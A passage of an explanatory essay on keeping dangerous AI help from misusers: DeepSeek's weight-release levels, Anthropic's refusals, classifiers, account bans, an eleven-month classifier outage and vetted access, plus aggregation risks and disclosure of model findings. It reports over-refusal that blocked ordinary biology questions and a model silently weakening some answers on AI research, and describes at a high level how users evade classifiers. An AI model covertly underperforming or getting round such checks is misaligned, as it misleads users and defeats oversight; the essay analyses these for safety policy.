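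This is good evidence for the letter's claim that defenders need open models, because it comes from a real attack on a company. The safeguards failed the victim, and a company that has just discovered intruders can't easily wait for a developer to approve it as a trusted user. A developer could reduce the problem by vetting likely defenders in advance or by training its classifiers to recognise an investigation. But any list will leave out some defenders, and an open model is a useful backup until the classifiers improve.

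The same freedom also helps attackers. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. In hacking, there are real cases of both attackers and defenders benefiting. Hugging Face's experience is weak evidence about biology, where defence is much slower.

The two sides differ most on what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for a product its maker can recall, but copies of open weights are already out by the time anyone demonstrates a harm, so the rule can only prevent the next release. Amodei's proposal suits an irreversible decision better, but it needs a test that can predict harm, and the gpt-oss study shows that even a careful test requires many assumptions. The proposal would also have to apply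 everywhere, as he acknowledged, since a model published in any country can be downloaded in all of them.

### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

DeepSeek was an unlikely company to adopt such tests. When it released version 3.2 of its model in December 2025, Transformer criticised it for publishing no safety tests, though South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* had reported that September, citing an unnamed source, that the company ran some internally. DeepSeek was not unusual in publishing none, since the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, only 3.6% of which came with published safety results. The Russian newspaper АиФ reported in *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* that as late as July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told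 investors that openness was an unshakeable principle even for the strongest models.

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that allows it to withhold model weights. The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek compares a new model with the best existing ones in each area, so a model that is mediocre overall can still face strict rules if it is unusually good at biology. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the policy's three levels.

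| Level | The model's ability | What DeepSeek requires |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It may host the model and publish the weights |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world's best | An analysis of unacceptable risks, strict precautions and explicit approval; before publishing weights, also a test without guardrails, and it considers releasing in stages |
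| L3 | Equal to or above the world's best | The same analysis; no publication of weights unless it can document a sufficient margin of safety |

The margin of safety is the gap between the risk that remains after all precautions and the level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If the company can't show a margin, it may delay the release, publish a different model or restrict some of the model's abilities. At L2, an internal ethics committee gives the approval.

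DeepSeek decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. Exame (2026) stresses that approval to offer a model on the company's website doesn't permit it to publish the file. The decisions are separate because a filter that runs on DeepSeek's own servers isn't copied with the weights, so tests of the website would show little about a downloaded copy. DeepSeek therefore plans to test candidates for publication with the service's protections switched off.

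Testing the model with its filters off shows what a stranger could get from it as downloaded, but not what they could get after retraining it. To estimate the worst case, DeepSeek would also need to retrain the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The company also assesses its own model against limits based mainly on expert judgement, and it need only record the margin of safety internally, where no outsider can check it.

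Another weakness of the levels is that they depend on what other companies have released. A model that could seriously help someone make a weapon would still count as L1 if a rival had already published a stronger one. That makes sense for marginal risk, since withholding the weaker model would achieve little. But if every company applied the same rule, each company's release would loosen the limits on the others, and the small steps that worried Wallace and colleagues would become permissible one at a time.

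DeepSeek has not yet withheld any model under the policy, and it insists that it doesn't regard openness as a risk in itself. Its first L3 model will be the real test of the policy. If the company offers that model only on its own servers, it will give up part of what made it popular, and the safety of the release will depend on how well it can monitor and limit what the model tells users.

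## What a developer can control while it runs the model itself

A developer that hosts its own model can put safeguards around the model as well as inside it, and can change them as soon as it finds a fault. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers on requests and answers, reviews account activity over time, and gives vetted users fuller access than the public. Much of the public evidence about how well these safeguards work, including evidence of their failures, comes from Anthropic itself.

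### Refusals trained into the model

A developer can train a model to refuse by adjusting its weights until it declines the kinds of request it should decline. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, because the model writes a short refusal in place of an answer. The model can also use the whole conversation to decide, so it can answer a nurse's question about a lethal dose and refuse the same question from someone who has just described a grudge against a relative.

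However, the model usually knows only what the user tells it, and users can lie or not know the real purpose of their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so even honest answers to a model's questions about its purpose would have been wrong.

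Refusals also affect people with good reasons to ask. Many chatbots won't discuss which mutations help the Covid virus spread, according to Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site retelling an article from TIME. James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, called this frustrating for researchers but thought it was the right decision.

People have repeatedly found ways past trained refusals. Amodei gave this as the reason Anthropic began adding classifiers as a "second line of defense" in mid-2025. People have repeatedly found ways past classifiers too.

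### Classifiers on requests and answers

A user who persuades the model to help still has to get the answer past a classifier. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model turns the rules into many example exchanges, and the classifiers learn from those. If the rules are too strict or too loose, Anthropic can rewrite them and retrain the classifiers without retraining Claude.

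Anthropic published its first results for these constitutional classifiers in January 2025. It tested them on 10,000 artificial attempts to get dangerous help from Claude, and they cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the range of chance, and running the model took 23.7% more computing.

The successor, published in January 2026, needs much less computing. A simple check on the model's internal activity screens every exchange, and only the suspicious ones go to a larger classifier. Anthropic reported that the new system wrongly refused 0.05% of ordinary requests and added about 1% to computing costs. It also reported that testers had spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system without finding a universal method, one that worked on all the test questions. This result is encouraging, but it isn't a block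 rate, so it can't be compared directly with the 95% from the year before.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's risk assessments, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this focus on universal methods. He argues that a single exchange could help a lot if the user is stuck at one point. Someone stuck on only one step of the eight-step project would not need a method that worked on all eight.

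Amodei wrote in January 2026 that in some models the classifiers accounted for close to 5% of the cost of inference, the computing used to answer requests. Observer put Anthropic's projected revenue for 2025 at $4.5 billion and its gross margin at 40%, which leaves about $2.7 billion for the cost of providing the service. If all of that had gone to inference, and classifiers had accounted for 5% of it in every model, they would have cost $135 million a year. The real figure was presumably lower, but even $135 million is only 3% of revenue, so computing cost is a weak excuse for a large company to leave classifiers out.

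### One dangerous exchange in a million

The greater burden falls on users whose harmless requests a classifier blocks. Even a very accurate classifier blocks many of them, because nearly all requests are harmless. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 out of 100 million exchanges with a model are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 would be correct.

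The table compares that classifier with a stricter one and with one that is better at telling the two kinds of exchange apart.

| Classifier | Dangerous exchanges stopped, of 100 | Harmless exchanges stopped | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Stricter: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,100 |
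| More discerning: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.015% | 95 | 15,000 | 1 in 160 |

The stricter classifier stops four additional dangerous exchanges, but it also stops 900,000 additional harmless ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the four could lead to. A developer might accept it to keep someone from building a weapon that could start a pandemic, but not to keep someone from stealing a password.

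The illustration also shows why a developer can't treat a flag as proof of guilt. Spending five minutes checking each of the first classifier's flags would take one full-time employee more than 8,000 hours, or over four years. 100 million exchanges is not a lot of traffic, since accounts that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba sent Claude nearly 3 million on their peak day.

### Reopening biology on Fable 5

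Anthropic chose something like the stricter classifier when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It had found in testing that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift in biology, so it blocked almost every biology question, including many that were obviously harmless. It estimated that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. Programmers and other users got the model sooner, but the blocking mostly affected biologists, doctors and students.

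Anthropic sent blocked questions to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model it calls a fallback. This is milder than a refusal because the user usually still gets an answer. But *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some sessions stopped mid-task and that the blocking became a running joke, with one observer complaining that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

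In August, Anthropic loosened the safeguards after rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The classifier now lets through most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic says Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

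Readers can't tell from the 85% figure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. In the illustration, the first classifier flags 100,095 exchanges, and only 95 of them are dangerous. An 85% cut would leave about 15,000 flags, which could include all 95 dangerous exchanges or none of them. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement includes no catch rate for either classifier. Outsiders therefore can't verify that the new classifier is better at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones, rather than just flagging fewer of both.

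A developer can also reduce its false positives by changing what it counts as dangerous. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in computer security than before, partly because the company now lets users of the new model search for software flaws, though not develop attacks that exploit them. The change may well be sensible, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them, and Hugging Face had to use an open model to investigate a break-in after a hosted one refused. But under the old rules, blocking a request to search for flaws would have counted as correct.

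### Reviewing accounts over time

Classifiers evaluate one request and its answer at a time, but many research projects involve thousands of requests over months. A developer can review an account's history to learn what the user is working on and sometimes who employs them. It can also use evidence from outside the conversation, such as payment details or links to accounts it has already closed.

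Reviewing past conversations requires records, which many customers don't want the developer to keep. Some businesses use hosted models with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the developer doesn't store their conversations. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to ask for this, but it leaves reviewers with nothing to check. Anthropic has announced a system that would store the records on infrastructure the customer controls. Until that system is ready, the company lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention.

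Review also takes place after the user has received at least some answers, and a banned user can return if the check on new accounts is weak. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, for violations of every kind. This shows that Anthropic enforces its rules, but it may also mean that many of the same people returned with new accounts.

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The bans for which it gave dates were in May. The scientists were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and most had links to state research programmes. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and did not claim that any of them meant harm.

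The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the work as civilian, but a military institute was to carry it out. One such request proves little, but Anthropic's investigators traced it to a platform that was reselling access to Claude to dozens of life scientists. They banned the accounts they could link to the platform and informed governments and other AI companies.

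The platform's operator returned within days. It had also arranged for other companies' more permissive models to receive the biology questions that Claude would refuse, and Claude had written much of the code for this. The virus research continued, with Claude helping to edit the results.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models had mainly given clerical help with planning and data analysis.

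In the other three cases, the classifiers mostly let the work continue. One person used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although someone who knows which genes to change to weaken a virus also knows which ones to preserve. Opus 5 also answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a question, so a blocked user can still get help from a capable model. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, and the classifier mostly allowed it. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were experts redesigning molecules that might become painkillers or poisons.

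The bans are a success for detection, since a blocked request led investigators to a network that no classifier could have identified from one exchange. They are weaker evidence of containment, because one operator returned within days and could turn to other companies' models. They also don't show that Anthropic stopped a weapon. Anthropic offered the cases as evidence of who uses its models and how, and in the two toxin cases it enforced its rule about supported countries, which an identical project at an American university would not have broken.

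Nobody can tell from the five cases how many others Anthropic missed. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A reviewer who can see an account's full history still has to judge what a virologist intends, which is hard even for inspectors who can visit the laboratory.

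### Eleven months without classifiers

In the worst known failure of Anthropic's safeguards, its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers and test its behaviour. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

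The cause was a software label intended for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so nothing alerted the people who review such records. Outside firms had hired and vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many of these firms could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. Most of the contractors could hold open conversations with the models, not just rate answers that Anthropic had chosen.

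When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a sample of 30 from the exercises. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that they found no clearly malicious use, only a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use.

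The search of 133 million exchanges found none that were clearly dangerous, which is fairly good evidence that no contractor openly used Claude to plan a biological weapon. At the invented rate in the illustration, about 133 of these exchanges would have been dangerous. But contractors doing paid work are not typical users. The search also relied on another classifier, and nobody can count how many dangerous exchanges that classifier missed. It would have had trouble detecting users like those in the September cases, whose questions look like ordinary science.

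The episode is stronger evidence about the safeguards than about the contractors. The 95% block rate from 2025 applies only to exchanges that pass through the classifiers. If one exchange in ten bypassed them, and dangerous requests were spread evenly, the overall block rate would be 85.5%. An attacker who knew about the gap would send every request through it, and the classifiers would block none of them. Mowshowitz writes that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had literally gone around them.

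Anthropic drew a similar conclusion. It wrote that the gap made it more likely that there were other problems of this kind it didn't know about, and raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible". It deserves some credit for publishing this, because no outsider could have found the gap. For the same reason, the lack of similar reports from other companies is only weak evidence that their safeguards have been running properly.

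### Fuller access for vetted users

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that a classifier can't be the only safeguard in advanced biology. If expert questions look the same whether their purpose is medical or military, any classifier strict enough to stop the harmful ones will also stop the useful ones. Anthropic therefore concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biology abilities is to check who users are before giving them access.

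OpenAI took this approach with GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model it announced on 16 April 2026. Vesti.bg reports that the model is much better than OpenAI's public models at chemistry, biology and experimental design. OpenAI offers it only to qualified organisations that have strict internal controls against misuse. A spokesperson said this lets the company give verified users more capable systems sooner.

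Anthropic sells nearly the same model in two forms. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company's disclosures, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights but different classifiers around them. Fable 5 is open to the public, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation. Anthropic has since set up verification programmes for security teams and life scientists, through which it offers vetted organisations a newer version, Mythos 5.2. This is efficient because the company has to train only one model. But it also means that settings on Anthropic's servers separate public access from an approved laboratory's access, and one wrong setting caused the contractor gap.

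Vetting gives the developer information that the other safeguards don't, such as a person's employer and whether that employer has a biosafety committee. But approval comes before use, so it can't show what an approved person does later or who else gets into the account. In April 2026, contractors at a data-labelling firm gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had never released to the public. They could have used the model for two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the access, but it learned from an outsider. After reviewing the logs, the company judged the risk to be low.

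Critics also ask why a private company should decide who may use such knowledge. Connor Leahy, the US director of the campaign group ControlAI, told TIME that nobody lets companies decide how much poison to put in a child's drinking water, because that is the government's job. Mark DeSaulnier, a Democratic congressman from California, also saw a role for the federal government. The companies imposed their April restrictions voluntarily, so they were also free to lift them.

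A case from June 2026 strengthens this objection. When Fable 5 blocks a question about biology or hacking, it tells the user. But Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had the model deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about AI research without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers who get a bad answer that looks complete may build on it, when an open refusal would have let them look elsewhere. Anthropic also does AI research itself, so it was deciding how well its product would help potential competitors.

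US officials already have some control over who can use AI models, as their restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 showed. Elected governments have a better claim to this power than companies do, but they would face the same difficulty of deciding who counts as a legitimate researcher. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, points out that this is harder to judge when the researcher is outside an American institution.

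Scientists who can't get approval lose the most. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes results the company obtained partly with Mythos models while it was still blocking life science research on its most capable model and preparing an access programme for scientists. A well-known American laboratory may only have to wait for such a programme to open, but a small university in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve may never qualify, even if it is tracking a dangerous strain of bird flu in local poultry.

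The plan to show the full H5N1 papers only to selected scientists had the same problem. A hosted model is easier to control than a paper because approved users receive only answers to their questions, and the developer can revoke their access. Users can still share those answers, and the developer still has to decide whom to approve.

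## When harmless answers add up to a hazard

An editor judges a paper as a whole, so a single decision covers everything readers will learn from it. The safeguards on a hosted model mostly check one request and its answer at a time. A user may collect hundreds of harmless answers over several weeks and combine them in a notebook that the developer never sees, so the user can end up with dangerous information that nobody decided to release.

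Governments and database managers faced this problem long before language models. Some of their remedies would also work for a hosted model, but the most rigorous one would not.

### Secrets made of unclassified parts

*Executive Order 13526* (2009), the White House's rules for classified information, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items don't. That relationship must also meet the usual standards for secrecy, so an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do.

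Suppose a naval base's fuel deliveries, canteen orders and staff holidays are all unclassified. Someone who puts the three lists side by side may be able to work out when a ship will sail. The base could safely release any one list, but it has a reason to keep the three together secret.

An official can apply this rule only to a compilation that somebody has already made or can foresee. NASA's version, which LegalFix's *§ 1203.302* reproduces, defines a compilation as an aggregate of "pre-existing" unclassified items. A model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, so its developer would have to guess which ones a user might collect.

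The order also applies only to information that the US government owns, produces or controls. A private citizen who compiles public facts is normally free to publish the result. Nuclear weapons are an exception because a separate law restricts information about them, and the government used that law to take *The Progressive* to court.

Almost any fact could be sensitive in some combination, so a rule about compilations can justify withholding nearly everything. The order tries to prevent this by telling officials not to classify when they seriously doubt the need. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper argues that officials still keep far too much secret, partly because nobody has strictly defined "damage to the national security". In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501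 original decisions to classify something and 49 million decisions that carried existing secrets into other documents. The figures don't show how many of these decisions were mistaken or concerned compilations, but they give an idea of how much work it takes to track secrets spread over many documents.

### Two averages and a salary

The problem is easier to see in a payroll database, because the secret is a number. Suppose a company's database answers questions about average pay but never about one person's pay. The company's ten employees earn 50,000 on average, and the nine other than Anna average 49,000. The ten salaries add up to 500,000 and the nine to 441,000, so Anna earns 59,000. Neither average reveals her pay by itself. A rule against questions about small groups wouldn't protect her, since one question covers ten people and the other covers nine.

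The company could check each new question against the ones it has already answered. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) objects that checking every question automatically is not feasible in practice, and that a refusal can itself reveal information. If a clinic's system answers "no" for patients who don't have a disease and refuses to answer for those who do, each refusal reveals that the patient has the disease. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) adds that users can get around the check by working together. Two of Anna's colleagues could ask one question each and combine the answers.

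The company could instead make the answers slightly wrong. If each average may be off by up to 500, the errors in the two totals can add up to 9,500, so Anna could earn anything from 49,500 to 68,500. The averages would still be accurate to about 1%. But if the system picks a new random error each time, someone who asks both questions 100 times and averages the answers will typically cut the error to a tenth.

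Giving the same wrong answer every time would stop people from doing this, but they could still ask many different questions. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, proved that someone who gets sufficiently accurate answers to enough questions can reconstruct most of a database's secrets. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the result for a database in which each person has one yes-or-no secret, such as whether they have a certain disease. The questioner already knows enough about these people to tell them apart, and asks how many in various groups have the disease. If there are 100 people and no answer is off by more than 5, someone who asks about every possible group can recover at least 80 of the secrets.

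If the questioner picks any list of guesses that fits all the answers to within 5, the list will be wrong about at most 20 people. Suppose it were wrong about more than 20. Then at least 11 of the mistakes would be in the same direction, say people with the disease whom the list marks as healthy. One of the questions was about exactly those people. The true count for that group is at least 11, and the list's count is 0. But both counts are within 5 of the system's answer, so they can't be more than 10 apart.

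Asking about every possible group drawn from 100 people would take about 10^30 questions, which nobody could do. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that when the errors are well below the square root of the number of people (well below 100 in a database of 10,000), the number of questions needed grows only in proportion to the number of people. According to Cohen and colleagues, the US Census Bureau demonstrated in 2018 that such reconstruction was a practical danger, and therefore adopted a stricter method, differential privacy, for data from the 2020 census.

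Differential privacy limits how much any answer can depend on one person's record. A leakage bound sets the largest factor by which changing that record can make an answer more or less likely. *Composition Basics* (Steinke, 2022) gives the simplest rule for several answers, which is to add their bounds.

| Answers, each with a bound of 0.1 | Total bound | How much likelier one person's record can make a set of answers |
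|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 10 | 22,000 times |

A single answer reveals almost nothing about anyone, but after 100 answers the guarantee offers almost no protection. Steinke also gives a rule under which the total grows more slowly if the system's owner accepts a tiny chance that the guarantee fails. If that chance is about one in a million, the total for 100 answers is 5.8 instead of 10. The bounds still add up when users choose each question after seeing the last answer, as people do in conversation. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, worked out exactly how far this accumulation can weaken the guarantee.

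Because the bounds add up, a database owner can treat them as a budget. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to dividing a sum of money among the parts of a system. OpenDP, a privacy software project, teaches a version in its lectures in which the system deducts each answer's bound from the budget and refuses to answer once too little is left. This solves the problem of harmless answers that add up, but it makes the answers less accurate. To keep 100 counts within a total of 1 under the simple rule, the owner can allow only 0.01 for each. Each count will then typically be wrong by about 140 people, compared with 14 at a bound of 0.1. An error of 140 hardly matters in a large city, but it makes the answers useless for a company with ten employees.

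### Why dangerous knowledge has no budget

A model's developer can't copy this solution, because a budget requires a defined secret. The owner of the payroll database knows that each person's salary is the secret and can calculate how much an answer depends on it. Dangerous knowledge has no agreed boundaries, and most of its parts have good uses. A fact about how a virus enters cells may help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and the developer can't calculate how much the fact would contribute to a weapon.

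Suppose a developer gave every answer a danger score and closed an account when its scores totaled 50. Someone planning an attack might need 40 answers that each score 1, and would finish before reaching the limit. A doctoral student who asked 400 such questions over a year would lose access in the second month. The total mostly reflects how much biology someone does, so lowering the limit to 30 would stop the attacker but shut the student out even sooner.

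Adding deliberate errors to an AI model's answers doesn't work the way it can for a payroll database. An average salary that is off by 1% is still useful, but a small error in a laboratory procedure may ruin a vaccine researcher's experiment. Someone who reaches one model's limit can also continue with a textbook or another company's model, whereas the payroll database may be the only place to learn an employee's salary.

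The trade-off between safety and usefulness carries over from databases to language models. *Differential Privacy* (2011) points out that a database has to reveal some information for its answers to be useful. Glukhov, Han and colleagues proved in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) that any defence that limits how much forbidden information a language model leaks across its answers also makes the model less useful. A developer would still have to measure how much usefulness a real product loses.

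Harmless answers may also add up when someone trains another model on them. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers could close about 40% of its gap in dangerous ability with an unrestricted frontier model. The safeguards still reduced the added danger. The safeguarded model's developer can't monitor what people then do with the open-weight model, and it has the same problem when rivals distill its model.

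### What a model doesn't know about its user

Making a model safer can only partly reduce a danger that depends on what users do with its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that with a few exceptions nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how and where people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful content is in the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails.

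They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of the questions a weapon maker would ask are about biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping. Their third example is closest to Bostrom's concern with true information. They cite research that found true but misleading social media posts had 50 times as much effect on vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise accurate news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context separately.

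Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, are harmful however they are used, and that models should refuse to produce them. They first listed sexual images of people who haven't consented as another exception, then corrected themselves because a model can't verify consent. Many developers get around this by having their models refuse to generate any nude images. This is sensible because most users lose little, whereas refusing to write any emails would make a model nearly useless.

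So a developer can make up for missing context by refusing a whole subject, if it is willing to lose the harmless uses, as Anthropic was for a time with biology on Fable 5. Biology is harder to give up than nude images but easier than email, and the right choice depends on how dangerous the model's help would be. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2024 that such help would add little, because the hard parts were getting materials and doing the laboratory work. The reanalysis of the 2025 laboratory trial suggests they underestimated the value of good advice. But their point about missing context still holds, and better models make it more important.

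In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. He objected to blanket statements that rule out either kind. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him less than the two titles suggest. They had written that training models to refuse isn't useless, but they wanted the main defences to be outside the model, such as scanners that catch phishing emails whether a human or a machine wrote them.

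The developer of a hosted model can recover some of the missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that judging an account is much easier than judging a single question, because the account may contain hundreds of questions and a reviewer may be able to match them to an attack that has already happened. Vetting adds information about who is asking. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes a voluntary American framework that relies on vetting and lets developers and officials choose "trusted partners" for early access to powerful models.

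But account review shows a developer only the context that passes through its own service. Anna's colleagues could defeat the payroll check by splitting their questions. The reselling platform that Anthropic banned in 2026 made a similar split possible by sending some biology questions to other companies' models, so each company saw only part of the project. The companies could see more by sharing evidence about suspicious accounts, as Anthropic did in that case, but they would also share information about scientists who had done nothing wrong.

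In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor found hardly any reliable evidence on how well such monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it. Anthropic's five cases have since added some, but outside testers might provide more. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer who finds a dangerous answer can train the model not to give it, but one who finds that ordinary answers can be combined into an attack may have no fix and will have to admit to selling the model anyway. This gives developers little reason to look for dangerous combinations, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that independent groups lead this testing.

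They also propose requiring anyone who hosts a model for others, including an open-weight one, to monitor for misuse and report it. This would cover companies that rent out access to open models, and could restore part of the oversight that a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. It would not apply to someone who runs a model on their own computer.

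## Dangerous findings made by models before release

A developer's own staff may make a dangerous discovery while testing a model. Classifiers, account reviews and vetting do not address this hazard, because they limit only what users learn from the model. The hazard exists even if the developer never releases the model, just as Bostrom's secret blueprint was a hazard while it lay in an unlocked drawer. The developer has to decide whom to tell, in what order and in how much detail, which depends largely on what defenders need to know before they can act.

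### Forty thousand toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to search for new drugs. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company's scientists to a conference to discuss how people might misuse such tools, a question they had never considered. The company's model generated new molecules and normally avoided toxic ones, but for the conference the scientists had it look for toxic ones instead. It generated 40,000 in less than six hours, according to *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022).

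Some of the candidates were known chemical weapons that had not been in the model's training data, which suggests that its predictions had some value. Many others were new, with a predicted toxicity above that of the known weapons. But the team made none of them, so nobody knows how many would be poisonous, stable, or possible to make, and a list of candidates is only an early step towards a weapon.

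The scientists published what they had done but didn't list the new molecules. In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the data and released the idea. They admitted that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. Other chemists with similar software could presumably produce their own list. Defenders could do little with the news immediately, because there was no single product to fix. The news was more useful to developers of such models. The team recommended that these developers offer their models through a programming interface and share code and data only on request.

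### Redesigned proteins and who may see them

Defenders needed the details of a dangerous finding from a 2025 study. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order for dangerous genes. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led from Microsoft, tested this software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants, all on a computer. Four screening programs missed many of the variants.

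The team told the programs' developers and the DNA companies about the result and otherwise kept it confidential for months while they worked on fixes. The updated programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work like the originals. That likelihood was a computer estimate, since the team made none of the dangerous proteins.

To improve their software, the developers had to examine the redesigned proteins, not just know that the screening had a weakness. Anyone who builds a new screening program will need them too. But an attacker could use the same data to learn which variants evade screening. When *Science* published the study in October 2025, the team therefore left out the sensitive data and some of the code, and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva.

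Under IBBIS's managed access system, researchers say who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. Its biosecurity reviewers, rather than Microsoft or the journal, decide on each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement restricting what they may do with the material. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and can open a tier to everyone once the danger has passed.

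The plan to show the H5N1 details only to selected scientists failed in 2012 partly because no body like IBBIS existed. Even with a signed agreement, IBBIS can't recover a file that somebody has passed on. Its reviewers have to judge strangers' purposes, as AI companies do when they vet users, but the reviewers presumably have far fewer applicants and can spend longer on each.

### Software flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

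Coordinated disclosure is the custom in computer security of letting a software maker patch a flaw before anyone publishes it. Although it didn't suit GPT-2, it suits flaws that a model finds in other people's software, because there is a maker to warn.

Anthropic followed the custom in April 2026, when it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It says it told the software's maintainers first, after human reviewers had checked the model's reports to avoid swamping maintainers with false alarms. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public but let selected companies and open-source developers use it to search their own code. It published details only of repaired flaws, which were less than 1% of the total at the time.

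That percentage suggests a weakness in coordinated disclosure, which works only if repairs roughly keep up with discoveries. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws in a month and the maintainers can repair 50 a month. The last repair would come after 20 months, but people who find flaws usually wait about three months before publishing them. They would have to either publish flaws that attackers could still use or stay silent for much longer while other people's models looked for the same flaws.

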